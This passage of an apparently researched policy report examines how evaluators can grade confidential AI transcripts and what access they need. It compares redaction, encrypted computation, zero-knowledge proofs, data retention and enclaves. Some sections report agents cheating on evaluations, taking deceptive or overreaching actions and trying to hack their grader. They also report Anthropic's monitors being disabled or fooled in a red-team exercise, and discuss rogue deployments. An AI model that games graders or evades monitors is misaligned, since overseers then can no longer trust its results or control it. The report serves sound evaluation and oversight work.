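| Hosted GPT-4o mini reads the original request | 88.2% | 100% |
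| Hosted GPT-4o mini reads a redacted request | 77.2% | 0% |
| Local Llama-3.1-8B works alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B rewrites the request for GPT-4o mini | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Mistral-Small rewrites the request for GPT-4o mini | 85.3% | 27.4% |

Redaction made the hosted model worse than a small local model that could read everything. An evaluator who redacts heavily to use a stronger grader could therefore get worse grading than a local model would provide. The 0% leakage for redaction is true by definition, because the researchers counted as private only the details that their redaction step had removed.

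Rewriting recovered 4 points of the 6.7-point gap between the local and hosted models. That is a difference of only nine or ten replies, and the judge model was unreliable. People who compared 50 pairs of replies agreed with it about two thirds of the time. Some rewritten prompts also lost the point of the request. In one case, the local model was supposed to rewrite an email but asked the hosted model about cheap transport instead.

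The low leakage depended on an automated prompt search that rewarded quality and penalised leaks. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, repeated the search without the penalty for six local models. Quality rose for five, but leakage rose for four. Llama-3.1-8B leaked 36% of the private details after this search. An evaluator therefore has to measure leakage for the exact pipeline it plans to use.

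Removing names may not be enough either. The same paper measures k-anonymity, the number of people who fit a description. Describing someone as a pregnant nurse in Austin greatly narrows who it could be, even without a name. Unreleased AI models are easier to identify than people because there are so few of them. A transcript that shows a model's tools, writing style and test date could reveal which model a codename like METR's "playful-panda" refers to.

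Transcripts are also much longer than these requests, which averaged about 1,450 characters. If the 7.5% leakage rate held for a transcript with 100 separate secrets, seven or eight would leak.

### When the secret is the evidence

Suppose a user tells an agent to publish a website using the key in one file, but the agent uses an administrator's key from another file. The evaluator considers the file names confidential.

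| Version | Instruction | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Use the key in deploy.txt | Used the key in admin.txt |
| Plain redaction | Use the key in [FILE] | Used the key in [FILE] |
| Numbered placeholders | Use the key in [FILE 1] | Used the key in [FILE 2] |

Plain redaction makes the agent appear to have followed its instructions, so even a perfect grader would miss the failure. Numbered placeholders show that the two keys are different, but not that the second was an administrator's, so the grader may underrate the severity.

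Placeholders don't help when the grader has to judge the secret itself. For example, to grade whether the agent gave the right temperature for a dangerous biology procedure, the grader needs to see the temperature. The local model could check it and report only "correct" or "incorrect", but then the local model is doing the grading. Raw chain of thought is even harder to redact because the developer wants to protect nearly every sentence.

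Redaction can also cause false alarms. If the local model removes the passage where a user gave permission, a harmless action looks like a violation. An evaluator can measure both effects by redacting public transcripts with known failures and counting how many of a hosted grader's verdicts change.

Rewriting seems more promising when the local grader requests a fact without sending the transcript. For example, GPT-5.4 Nano badly overrated the severity of the website token in Apollo Research's study, though the token was public by design. A local grader could query a hosted model about whether tokens of that type are meant to be public, which would reveal nothing about the agent or the user. Alloula and colleagues found that short explanations helped weaker graders, which suggests this could work, but *PAPILLON* did not test grading.

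### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. As a toy example, suppose an evaluator wants a server to add 5 and 7 without seeing either. The evaluator adds a secret 100 to the 5 and a secret 300 to the 7, then sends 105 and 307. The server returns 412, and the evaluator subtracts the 400 it added to get 12. Real schemes can also multiply. Most of a language model's computation is addition and multiplication, and the schemes approximate the rest.

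Encrypted computation would suit confidential grading very well because the provider would keep its weights on its own machines, and only the evaluator could decrypt the transcript and the verdict. Tampering with the hardware would not reveal the transcript, as it could with an enclave.

The obstacle to encrypted computation is speed. Each multiplication uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further calculation, and the server has to restore that capacity with a slow operation called bootstrapping. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reduced the number of these operations in a system that runs entirely on the server. The system ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, on one H100 GPU. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds (77 minutes), and each generated token took another 544 seconds. At that rate,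 a 100-token verdict would take about 16 hours.

Those 544 seconds are a nearly ninefold improvement on the unoptimised system, but GPT-2 small is useless as a grader because it can read only 1,024 tokens at a time. The coding transcripts in Peng and colleagues' test averaged 49,400 tokens. GLM-5.1, which Pour Demain ran in an enclave at nearly normal speed, has about 6,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

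The data owner's machine can do some of the work in encrypted computation. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), one encrypted run of a model for genetic data took about 6,600 seconds. The data owner's processor accounted for 956 of those seconds, partly because it re-encrypted intermediate results. A version without this help needed more than the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory. The total time excludes network delays.

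*Cachemir* (2026) covers models up to Llama-3-8B on one GPU, although it estimates total running times from separate measurements of each component. An 8B model of that generation would be a poor choice for grading, since its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, was close to chance in several of the grading tests. *AEGIS* (2026) explains that the encrypted data and encoded weights quickly outgrow a single GPU as the text gets longer, so it spreads the work over several GPUs, as does *TurboFHE* (2026).

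### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number between computers that belong to different organisations. To hide the number 12, an evaluator could give one computer 40 and another −28. If the evaluator chooses the split at random, neither number alone reveals anything about the 12. The computers can add secret numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model needs an enormous number of multiplications.

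The grader's owner can split its weights the same way, so the method could in principle solve the three-party problem that makes enclaves difficult. But every party has to trust that the others won't pool their shares, and a developer may be reluctant to hand even random-looking pieces of its best model to outsiders.

Encrypted computation is also slow. *FESC* (2026), which proposes a different type of model for long encrypted texts, cites a system called PUMA that took five minutes to generate one token with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. At that rate, a 100-token verdict would take more than eight hours, even with a short prompt.

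### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider could secretly grade a transcript with a cheaper model than the one it promised. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it, can rule this out. Here the statement would be that a particular model produced a particular grade from a particular transcript and rubric.

*NanoZK* (2026) shows how a grader's owner can prove that it ran the announced model correctly. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model, records a fingerprint of the data passed between consecutive layers, and creates a proof that each layer's calculation was correct. The evaluator checks that all the proofs are valid and that the commitment belongs to the announced model. Different computers can prove different layers in parallel, which saves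 a lot of time.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the grader's weights from the evaluator, but by itself it does not hide the transcript from whoever runs the grader, because the grader's owner needs both the weights and the transcript to create the proof.

Proofs that a particular model produced the grades could be more useful when the developer does the grading. A developer could grade its own model's raw chain of thought with an agreed grader and give an outside evaluator only the grades and the proofs. The evaluator would know that the agreed grader had produced the grades, but not that they were right or that the developer had included every transcript. For example, valid proofs would not have revealed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation was incomplete.

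Proofs are faster than encrypted computation but still slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), creating a proof with 32 processor threads took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small on 16 tokens and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an existing system on Llama-2-7B, which took 388 seconds to create a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, needed 131 seconds for a 13B model on 512 tokens.

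Long transcripts would take far longer. In *zkLLMPoT*'s tests on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the total time was 41 to 59 seconds, and one step of the attention mechanism took 56% to 64% of it. This step's work grows with the square of the text's length. A transcript of 49,400 tokens is about 96 times as long as the test text, so the step would take roughly 9,300 times as long, or two and a half to four days per transcript, with a model too small to grade it well.

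*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster method, whose proofs take 12 milliseconds to check. It is faster because it checks only one path through the network. Each proof also includes some of the weights, which the owner of a closed frontier model is unlikely to agree to disclose.

### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention costs little and does not affect grading quality, because the frontier grader reads the unaltered transcript. The contract protects against later leaks, staff access and training on the data, but the provider's computers still process the text, so this protection depends on the provider keeping its promise.

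By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention, and OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models and customers after written notice. Depending on the reason, OpenAI may then keep the content in encrypted logs that people normally can't read, or let staff review content that its classifiers flag.

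OpenAI's zero-retention agreements have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Its services for running evaluations and for processing requests in bulk are also ineligible for zero retention, although both are natural choices for grading transcripts. An evaluator has to send transcripts through an eligible service, or OpenAI may store them despite the agreement.

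### Do the newest models offer it?

In August 2026, OpenAI committed to keeping zero retention for its frontier models (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). It also announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests. Either the customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but not the text that triggered it.

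Anthropic's default is stricter. It keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days for some models, including Claude Fable 5.2, according to its *Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the reason that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of variations of a prompt until one works. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained text, but a small group of approved reviewers may if an automated system flags it. Flagged text can also be kept for longer than 30 days.

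This exception matters for safety evaluations because automated systems are likely to flag transcripts about hacking or biological weapons. The most sensitive transcripts are therefore the most likely to reach a human reviewer.

Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic intends to replace this arrangement with a system it describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and alerts go to their own staff, with no human review by Anthropic required. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public beta began in November. A qualifying evaluator could therefore keep flagged transcripts away from Anthropic's reviewers, though Anthropic's automated systems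 would still analyse them. Older Claude models remain available with ordinary zero retention.

Using a model through a cloud company can change who receives the transcript. Google Cloud requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Amazon's AWS keeps prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5.1 for its own human safety review but does not require customers to share them with Anthropic. An evaluator with another developer's secrets would probably prefer Amazon's arrangement, because Anthropic competes with that developer. Google Cloud also keeps logs of everything customers send to OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models for up to 30 days, unless the customer has an approved exemption.

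### The 2025 preservation order

A court can override a promise to delete data. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted it to keep ChatGPT's outputs as possible evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep all the outputs and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not commit to doing so.

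On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Willison, a software developer, notes that the order covered API outputs for paying customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. An evaluator who had used the API under those ordinary terms could no longer count on OpenAI deleting the grader's replies, which can quote or summarise the transcript.

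Judge Wang refused OpenAI's request to reconsider. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the company's duty to save new data as of 26 September 2025, except outputs for accounts linked to a list of web domains that the publishers had identified. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

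The order concerned logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted. Under zero retention, a provider doesn't write the customer's text to a log, so there is nothing to preserve. This protects the text much better than a promise to delete it after 30 days. But a later order could require a provider to start recording, and the evaluator might learn of it only after sending more transcripts.

### Comparing the routes

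A no-retention contract is a reasonable choice for an evaluator's unpublished test questions when the main worry is that they will end up in training data. It is a poor choice for raw chain of thought from one developer's model if a rival hosts the grader, and it doesn't give anyone permission to send classified material. For those transcripts, a strong local grader is the safest option now, followed by an enclave on hardware that all the parties trust.

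| Route | What it hides | From whom | Main cost | Effect on grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction or rewriting | Only the secrets the local model finds | Grader's provider | Some secrets leak | Can remove the evidence |
| Homomorphic encryption | Transcript and verdict | Grader's provider | Hours per verdict with a tiny model | Small in principle, but no strong grader can run |
| Multi-party computation | Transcript and weights | All parties, unless they collude | Minutes per token with a 7B model | Small in principle, but no strong grader can run |
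| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights and, if needed, the transcript | Whoever checks the proof, but not whoever runs the grader | Minutes for short texts, days for long ones | None, but confirms which model graded |
| Zero data retention | Nothing during grading | Anyone who later gains access to the provider's logs | Approval and exceptions | None |
| Local grader | Whole transcript | Everyone outside the boundary | Hardware | Small with the best open-weight models, large with small ones |
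| Enclave | Transcript and, if needed, the weights | Machine's operator, unless it breaks the protection | Setup and up to a third more time | None for the same model, but closed models are hard to obtain |

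## What access do outside and government evaluators need?

An evaluator can use a strong local grader, an enclave or a no-retention contract only if whoever controls the transcripts allows it. Proposals for outside access mostly cover the model, information about the model and testing time. They should also cover grading, because an evaluator who is allowed to read every transcript but has only a weak grader will still miss many failures. This is an inference from the grading studies above. The main access proposals come close to this recommendation in places, but none includes it.

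### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompt it, read its raw chain of thought, use versions without safety training, switch off safety filters | System prompt, list of safeguards and their performance, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
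| AL2 | Fine-tune it, see the probability it gives each token | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal activity, test the safety filters directly | Full internal test reports and transcripts, breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous capability. Fine-tuning, for example, can bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts don't.

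A weak grader can cancel the benefit of deeper access. Suppose a dangerous behaviour appears in 10 of 1,000 runs with basic access and in 15 with deeper access. A grader with 90% recall finds 9 of the 10 failures, and a grader with 60% recall finds 9 of the 15. An evaluator that negotiates for months for deeper access, but then has to use the weaker grader, may find no more failures than before.

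None of the three levels includes a grader, but each gives the evaluator more confidential text to grade. AL1 provides raw chain of thought, and AL3 adds the developer's own test transcripts. The more access evaluators have, the more they need a strong grader inside the boundary.

Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that evaluators with short deadlines usually can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. Installing a local grader, adjusting its prompt and checking it against expert labels also takes time. Evaluators with a short deadline are therefore more likely to use a grader that is already running, which on a developer's premises is probably the developer's own.

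### Audits of whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader proposal that independent auditors check a company's safety and security claims, much as financial auditors check its accounts. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical problems but also stand to benefit from more audits.

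The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors work for a few weeks or months and largely take the company's statements at face value. At the second, they spend months gathering direct evidence. The third adds continuous access to all of the company's relevant activities, and the fourth is meant to detect even well-planned deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider the third and fourth infeasible for now.

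Their access terms come closest to giving auditors a right to grade. Under these terms, auditors should get enough computing power to run and repeat tests, good tools for inspecting logs, and technical help from the company. Auditors should choose their own metrics and decide what counts as success or failure. The company should not view, keep or train on the auditors' test material without their consent.

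A grader could count as one of the tools, and the freedom to set criteria covers the rubric. But a company could meet these terms and still offer only its own model as the grader. Auditors who can write the rubric but can't choose the model that applies it would have only part of the independence that Brundage and colleagues want.

An audit's budget also needs to cover grading. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit about $1 million or more. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of OpenAI's model credits, so reading transcripts alone could cost as much as a first-level audit. If the company pays in credits, the auditors can spend them only on that company's models.

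When information is too sensitive to share, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse it and giving auditors the result. Auditors could then learn about material they would otherwise never see. But they would see only what the AI system includes, so its output could hide failures just as a weak grader can. GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries of the Hugging Face attack tended to favour the agents, and the investigators could notice this only because they were allowed to read the originals.

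Auditors could test a summariser by inserting known failures into some transcripts and counting how many appear in the summaries. Brundage and colleagues also propose mathematical proofs that such software has certain properties. A proof could show that the approved summariser ran and leaked nothing, but not that the summary was fair.

### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall and colleagues give the conflict between developers and evaluators a formal definition. Let *P*ₘ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*ₘ what the owner requires from the evaluator. *P*ₑ and *R*ₑ are the same for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when each side requires something that the other wants to hide:

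*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

∩ means the information two sets share, and ∅ means no information. Bucknall and colleagues apply the definition to testing and do not discuss grading tools, but it fits grading well. The evaluator requires the raw chain of thought, which the owner wants to hide. The owner requires assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits. If the owner gets this assurance by watching the evaluator's work, it may see the rubric and the reference answers.

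One solution Bucknall and colleagues propose is a neutral intermediary that sees everything and passes on only what each side needs. It could also run the grader, so that the grader's provider would not see the transcript and the developer would not see the rubric. It would need strong hardware and staff whom both sides trust. Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up this much control.

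### What METR obtained for its Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is the best recent example of what companies will voluntarily share with evaluators. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies shared their most capable internal models, along with information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

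METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved the secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. No company could veto it, an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit some reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

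The companies still had considerable control. Each could leave the project without public notice at any time before it approved its disclosures. Each could also redact or anonymise its information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR describes the project as a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability.

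METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026 but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The evidence in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure. In some runs on long tasks, an agent seemed to succeed but had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way. An automatic pass mark would count such a run as a success, so someone or something had to examine what the agent had done.

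METR also plotted incidents by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to hide this. Both require judging the agent's intentions, and graders can make large mistakes when they do so. Neither the report's executive summary nor the *Progress Report* names a model that read the transcripts or gives an error rate for one.

This matters more for some of METR's findings than for others. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions. Confirmed cases are enough to support that finding, and any missed cases would strengthen it. But METR also says that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. A grader with low recall could lead to the same finding even if such cases existed, so readers need to know how METR searched for them.

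In a related exercise with deeper access, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors, the software that checks the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. The monitors do much the same job as a grader, but while the agents are working. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. If the monitors had also had access to the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempts almost immediately.

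The exercise is a good model for checking a developer's grader, although it measured how well the monitors resisted a deliberate attack, not how often they miss ordinary failures. An evaluator with this kind of access could insert known failures into the system and measure the grader's recall instead of relying on the developer's figures.

### Why developers set limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees token probabilities can work out details of a model's size and design. Records of successful attacks on a model's safeguards could help criminals if they leaked. An evaluator that works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who may be busy preparing a release.

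Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues add the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers. Members of a clean team may read both companies' secrets but may not take part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

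Some of these protections make grading harder. A company laptop with no outside connection keeps transcripts from leaving the company, but the evaluator also can't use hosted graders and has to rely on whichever models the company has installed. An access agreement that includes this kind of restriction should also specify which graders will be available.

Critics of voluntary access worry about evaluators' independence. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer can walk away if it dislikes an evaluator's terms. METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relationships with companies affected both the option to leave silently and how readily it objected to redactions. A reader commenting on METR's summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

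Payment creates similar pressure. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on its findings may still expect those findings to affect its future work or access. They want payment models that don't rely on the audited company, and limits on how much an auditor can earn from one client. In other fields, auditors often set that limit at 10% or 15% of their annual fees. A large gift of model credits deserves the same scrutiny, since an evaluator that can't afford to replace the credits depends on the giver.

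Developers can object that evaluations get worse when evaluators keep their methods secret. After an early audit by ARC, the organisation that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues quote this and reply that more information about the model could give evaluators much of the same benefit. A reasonable division of work for grading would therefore be for the developer to explain its tools and log formats, which a grader can easily misread, while the evaluator keeps its rubric private and chooses the grader.

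### Grading on classified networks

Government evaluators have an additional problem when a test covers classified subjects. If the correct answer to a question about nuclear weapons is classified, a transcript in which a model gives that answer may be classified too. The grader then has to run on a network approved for classified material, and anyone who checks its verdicts needs a security clearance. The rubric may also be classified, because it contains the correct answer.

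Countries may not be able to share the work either. Brundage and colleagues note that the law often protects model outputs about nuclear technology, and that export controls can stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information. CAISI and the UK institute might therefore each need their own graders and expert labels, even when testing the same model.

Frontier models have been available in classified settings since the NNSA's tests of Claude in 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Anthropic's June 2025 announcement of its Claude Gov models for US national security customers, and CAISI's agreements with three other developers also cover classified testing. But permission to test a model does not automatically include permission to use it as a grader, so agencies should ask for both.

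With both permissions, a government could avoid the three-party problem that makes closed graders difficult for private evaluators to use. Suppose an agency runs two developers' models on its own classified machines. Each model could grade the other's transcripts, giving the agency a strong grader from an unrelated family, and neither developer would see the other's reasoning or the agency's rubric. The developers would have to trust the government with their weights, but they already have to do this if their models run on government machines for testing. No source proposes this arrangement, and the developers would have to agree to it.

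The fallback is an open-weight model on the same network. An agency that can't use Chinese models has to accept a grader about half a year behind the best closed models. The time it takes to approve new software for a classified network could lengthen that lag.

### Sending out the rubric instead of the data

The NNSA and Anthropic worked on the nuclear classifier without moving any classified data. The NNSA's list of warning signs was much like a rubric that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read.

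This method works when experts can describe a failure without revealing the secret behind it. A grader can use a list of warning signs to recognize worrying conversations, but not to check a technical answer when the correct answer is itself the secret. The method therefore suits filters for suspicious conversations better than tests of a model's weapons knowledge.

The classifier's specificity of 100% also came from a small test. If half of the roughly 300 invented prompts were harmless, no false alarms in 150 would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2%. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that would be up to 20,000 false alarms a day. A government agency that shares a rubric this way should also ask for results on real conversations, which the developer can send without sending the conversations themselves.

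### How government bodies obtain access

CAISI and the UK institute get access through agreements with developers. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic let both bodies test several versions of their safety filters. The companies also shared details of the safeguards' design, known vulnerabilities, content policies and the filters' scores.

Access to those scores is close to what evaluators need for grading. A safety filter scores text much as a grader does, so an evaluator with the filter's scores can compare them with expert labels and calculate its recall and specificity. The two bodies wanted to find weaknesses in the filters, but developers could offer the same access to the graders they used for their published safety results.

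The EU's position rests more on law. Bucknall and colleagues cite Article 92(2) of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Those experts would face the same questions about confidential transcripts as other outside evaluators, so the Commission should specify in their terms of appointment where they will grade transcripts and which models they may use for grading.

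Government bodies also draw on private evaluators. METR works with the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, which at least one government unit uses. Shared software like Hawk could include tested grading prompts and public transcripts with known failures, so that each government would not have to start from scratch. Each would still have to check the grader on its own secret material.

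### What laws and proposals require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most detailed access rules. Companies that sign it commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues report that, under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. For outside monitoring after a release, companies have to provide the versions of a model with the fewest safety measures, along with their chains of thought. Evaluators also get training data, test sets and earlier results where relevant.

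The terms that Charnock and colleagues describe don't mention a grader. The code requires adequate resources for evaluators, and an evaluator could argue that these include a capable grader. But Charnock and colleagues warn that the code is open to interpretation, so a developer could argue the opposite. The AI Office could settle the question by issuing guidance, without changing the code.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator who can collect transcripts but can't grade them accurately arguably doesn't have this access. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. An evaluator who uses a grader supplied by the tested company could reasonably disclose that as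 a conflict.

In the United States, the states have acted first. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) about a year ago. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's implementation of the law to affect AI governance in other states and countries. Interest in mandatory audits is also growing in the United States and abroad, as News From The States (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*.

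Massachusetts could go further by requiring independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risks. Its Senate approved this requirement as part of an economic development bill, but the House version doesn't include it (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). A committee from both chambers has been negotiating since 30 July, and the bill dies if the chambers don't pass a final version by 5 January 2027.

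A legal requirement would improve evaluators' bargaining position, since developers could no longer refuse to be tested. But it could do harm if it required a test without ensuring that evaluators could grade it properly. An evaluator with a poor grader could then give a dangerous model a clean result, and the developer could present this as proof of compliance.

### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside companies

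Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei's reason was that, although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

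By November, Anthropic had begun working with these evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making such arrangements part of federal law. Its plan has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei also says that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

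Evaluators embedded in the company could solve much of the grading problem, because the transcripts would never have to leave. The evaluators could stay long enough to label samples and test graders properly, and they might also be able to use internal models stronger than any on the market.

But access like an employee's doesn't necessarily include a choice of grader. Employees normally use the tools their company has approved, which may not include another developer's model. If embedded evaluators can use only the company's own models, they would have a very strong grader with a conflict of interest, as at OpenAI. A law based on Amodei's principles should therefore give them the right to bring in at least one unrelated model, even if it is somewhat weaker.

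### Four ways to include grading

Developers, evaluators and governments could add grading to access arrangements in the four ways below. These options can be combined, but they differ greatly in cost and in how many parties have to agree.

| Option | Problem it addresses | Who has to agree | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of graders on premises | The available grader is weak or comes from the tested company | Developer | Hardware and setup time |
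| Disclosure of the grader and its error rates | Readers can't judge how many failures the grader missed | Evaluator, and the developer if it approves publications | Does not improve the grading itself |
| Expert-labelled samples | Nobody knows the grader's error rates on secret material | Whoever controls the transcripts | Takes a lot of experts' time |
| Publicly funded secure computing | Evaluators lack hardware, and developers don't trust one another | Government and each participating developer | Slow to build and an attractive target for spies |

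**Evaluators need a choice of graders on premises.** Before the evaluation starts, the evaluator names an open-weight model, and the developer installs it on machines with no outside connection. The evaluator checks the hashes of the model's files to confirm that nobody has altered the files. Hardware for Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, rents for about $64 an hour, so running it around the clock for four weeks would cost about $43,000. That is 7% to 14% of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a first-level audit. A large set of transcripts would need more machines, but the evaluator could limit this by having the developer's model grade every transcript and the unrelated open-weight model grade only a random sample.

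**Disclosure of the grader and its error rates.** Evaluators should report the grader's name and version, who controlled it, and its recall and specificity with their margins of error. Suppose an evaluator grades 1,000 transcripts, and experts confirm none of the flagged ones as real failures. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate then depends on the grader's recall. It is about 0.33% if recall is 90%, 0.5% if recall is 60%, and about 1.4% if recall is 21%, as it was for Qwen3.5-4B on ATBench.

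These percentages reveal very little about the transcripts, so confidentiality is a weak reason for leaving them out. The case for withholding the rubric is stronger, because a developer could tune a model to it. A model might also try to manipulate its grader. In Ball's account of Amodei's September essay, the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hack the grader scoring them. The evaluator can give the rubric to a regulator in confidence and publish only the error rates. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar split for audits, with full reports for company boards and some regulators, and summaries for the public.

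To measure error rates on secret material, evaluators need samples labelled by experts who are permitted to read it. The reading takes longer than most access periods allow. The coding transcripts in Peng and colleagues' test averaged 49,400 tokens, or about 37,000 words, which take about two and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. If two experts each label 200 such transcripts, they need nearly 1,000 hours in total. An evaluator would need about six people working full time to finish within the EU code's 20 business days, or about 25 to finish within a week.

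Most evaluators can't hire 25 cleared experts for a week, so it is better to let the experts keep reading transcripts after the evaluator's access to the model ends. The transcripts can stay on the developer's premises or on a classified network. The evaluator can publish a preliminary result before a release and correct it later. The developer has to provide some supervision but doesn't have to delay the release. As a quick check before the release, two experts could label 50 transcripts in about 250 hours, though such a small sample would detect only large errors.

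A government could pay for a secure computing centre that several developers trust with their transcripts. Evaluators would share strong open-weight graders there, and developers might eventually let closed models run in enclaves, since a neutral operator would control the hardware. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments, philanthropists and AI companies fund research on confidential evaluations at a scale suited to frontier models. A shared centre would go beyond funding research, and it would most help small evaluators, who can't afford the hardware themselves.

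The centre would also hold several companies' secrets, so a single break-in could expose them all. It could reduce this risk by storing each developer's material separately and deleting it after the experts finish their checks. Governments could also use their buying power to get developers to take part. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits before agencies buy AI for health or defence, and such a requirement could allow evaluators to grade the model's transcripts at the public centre.
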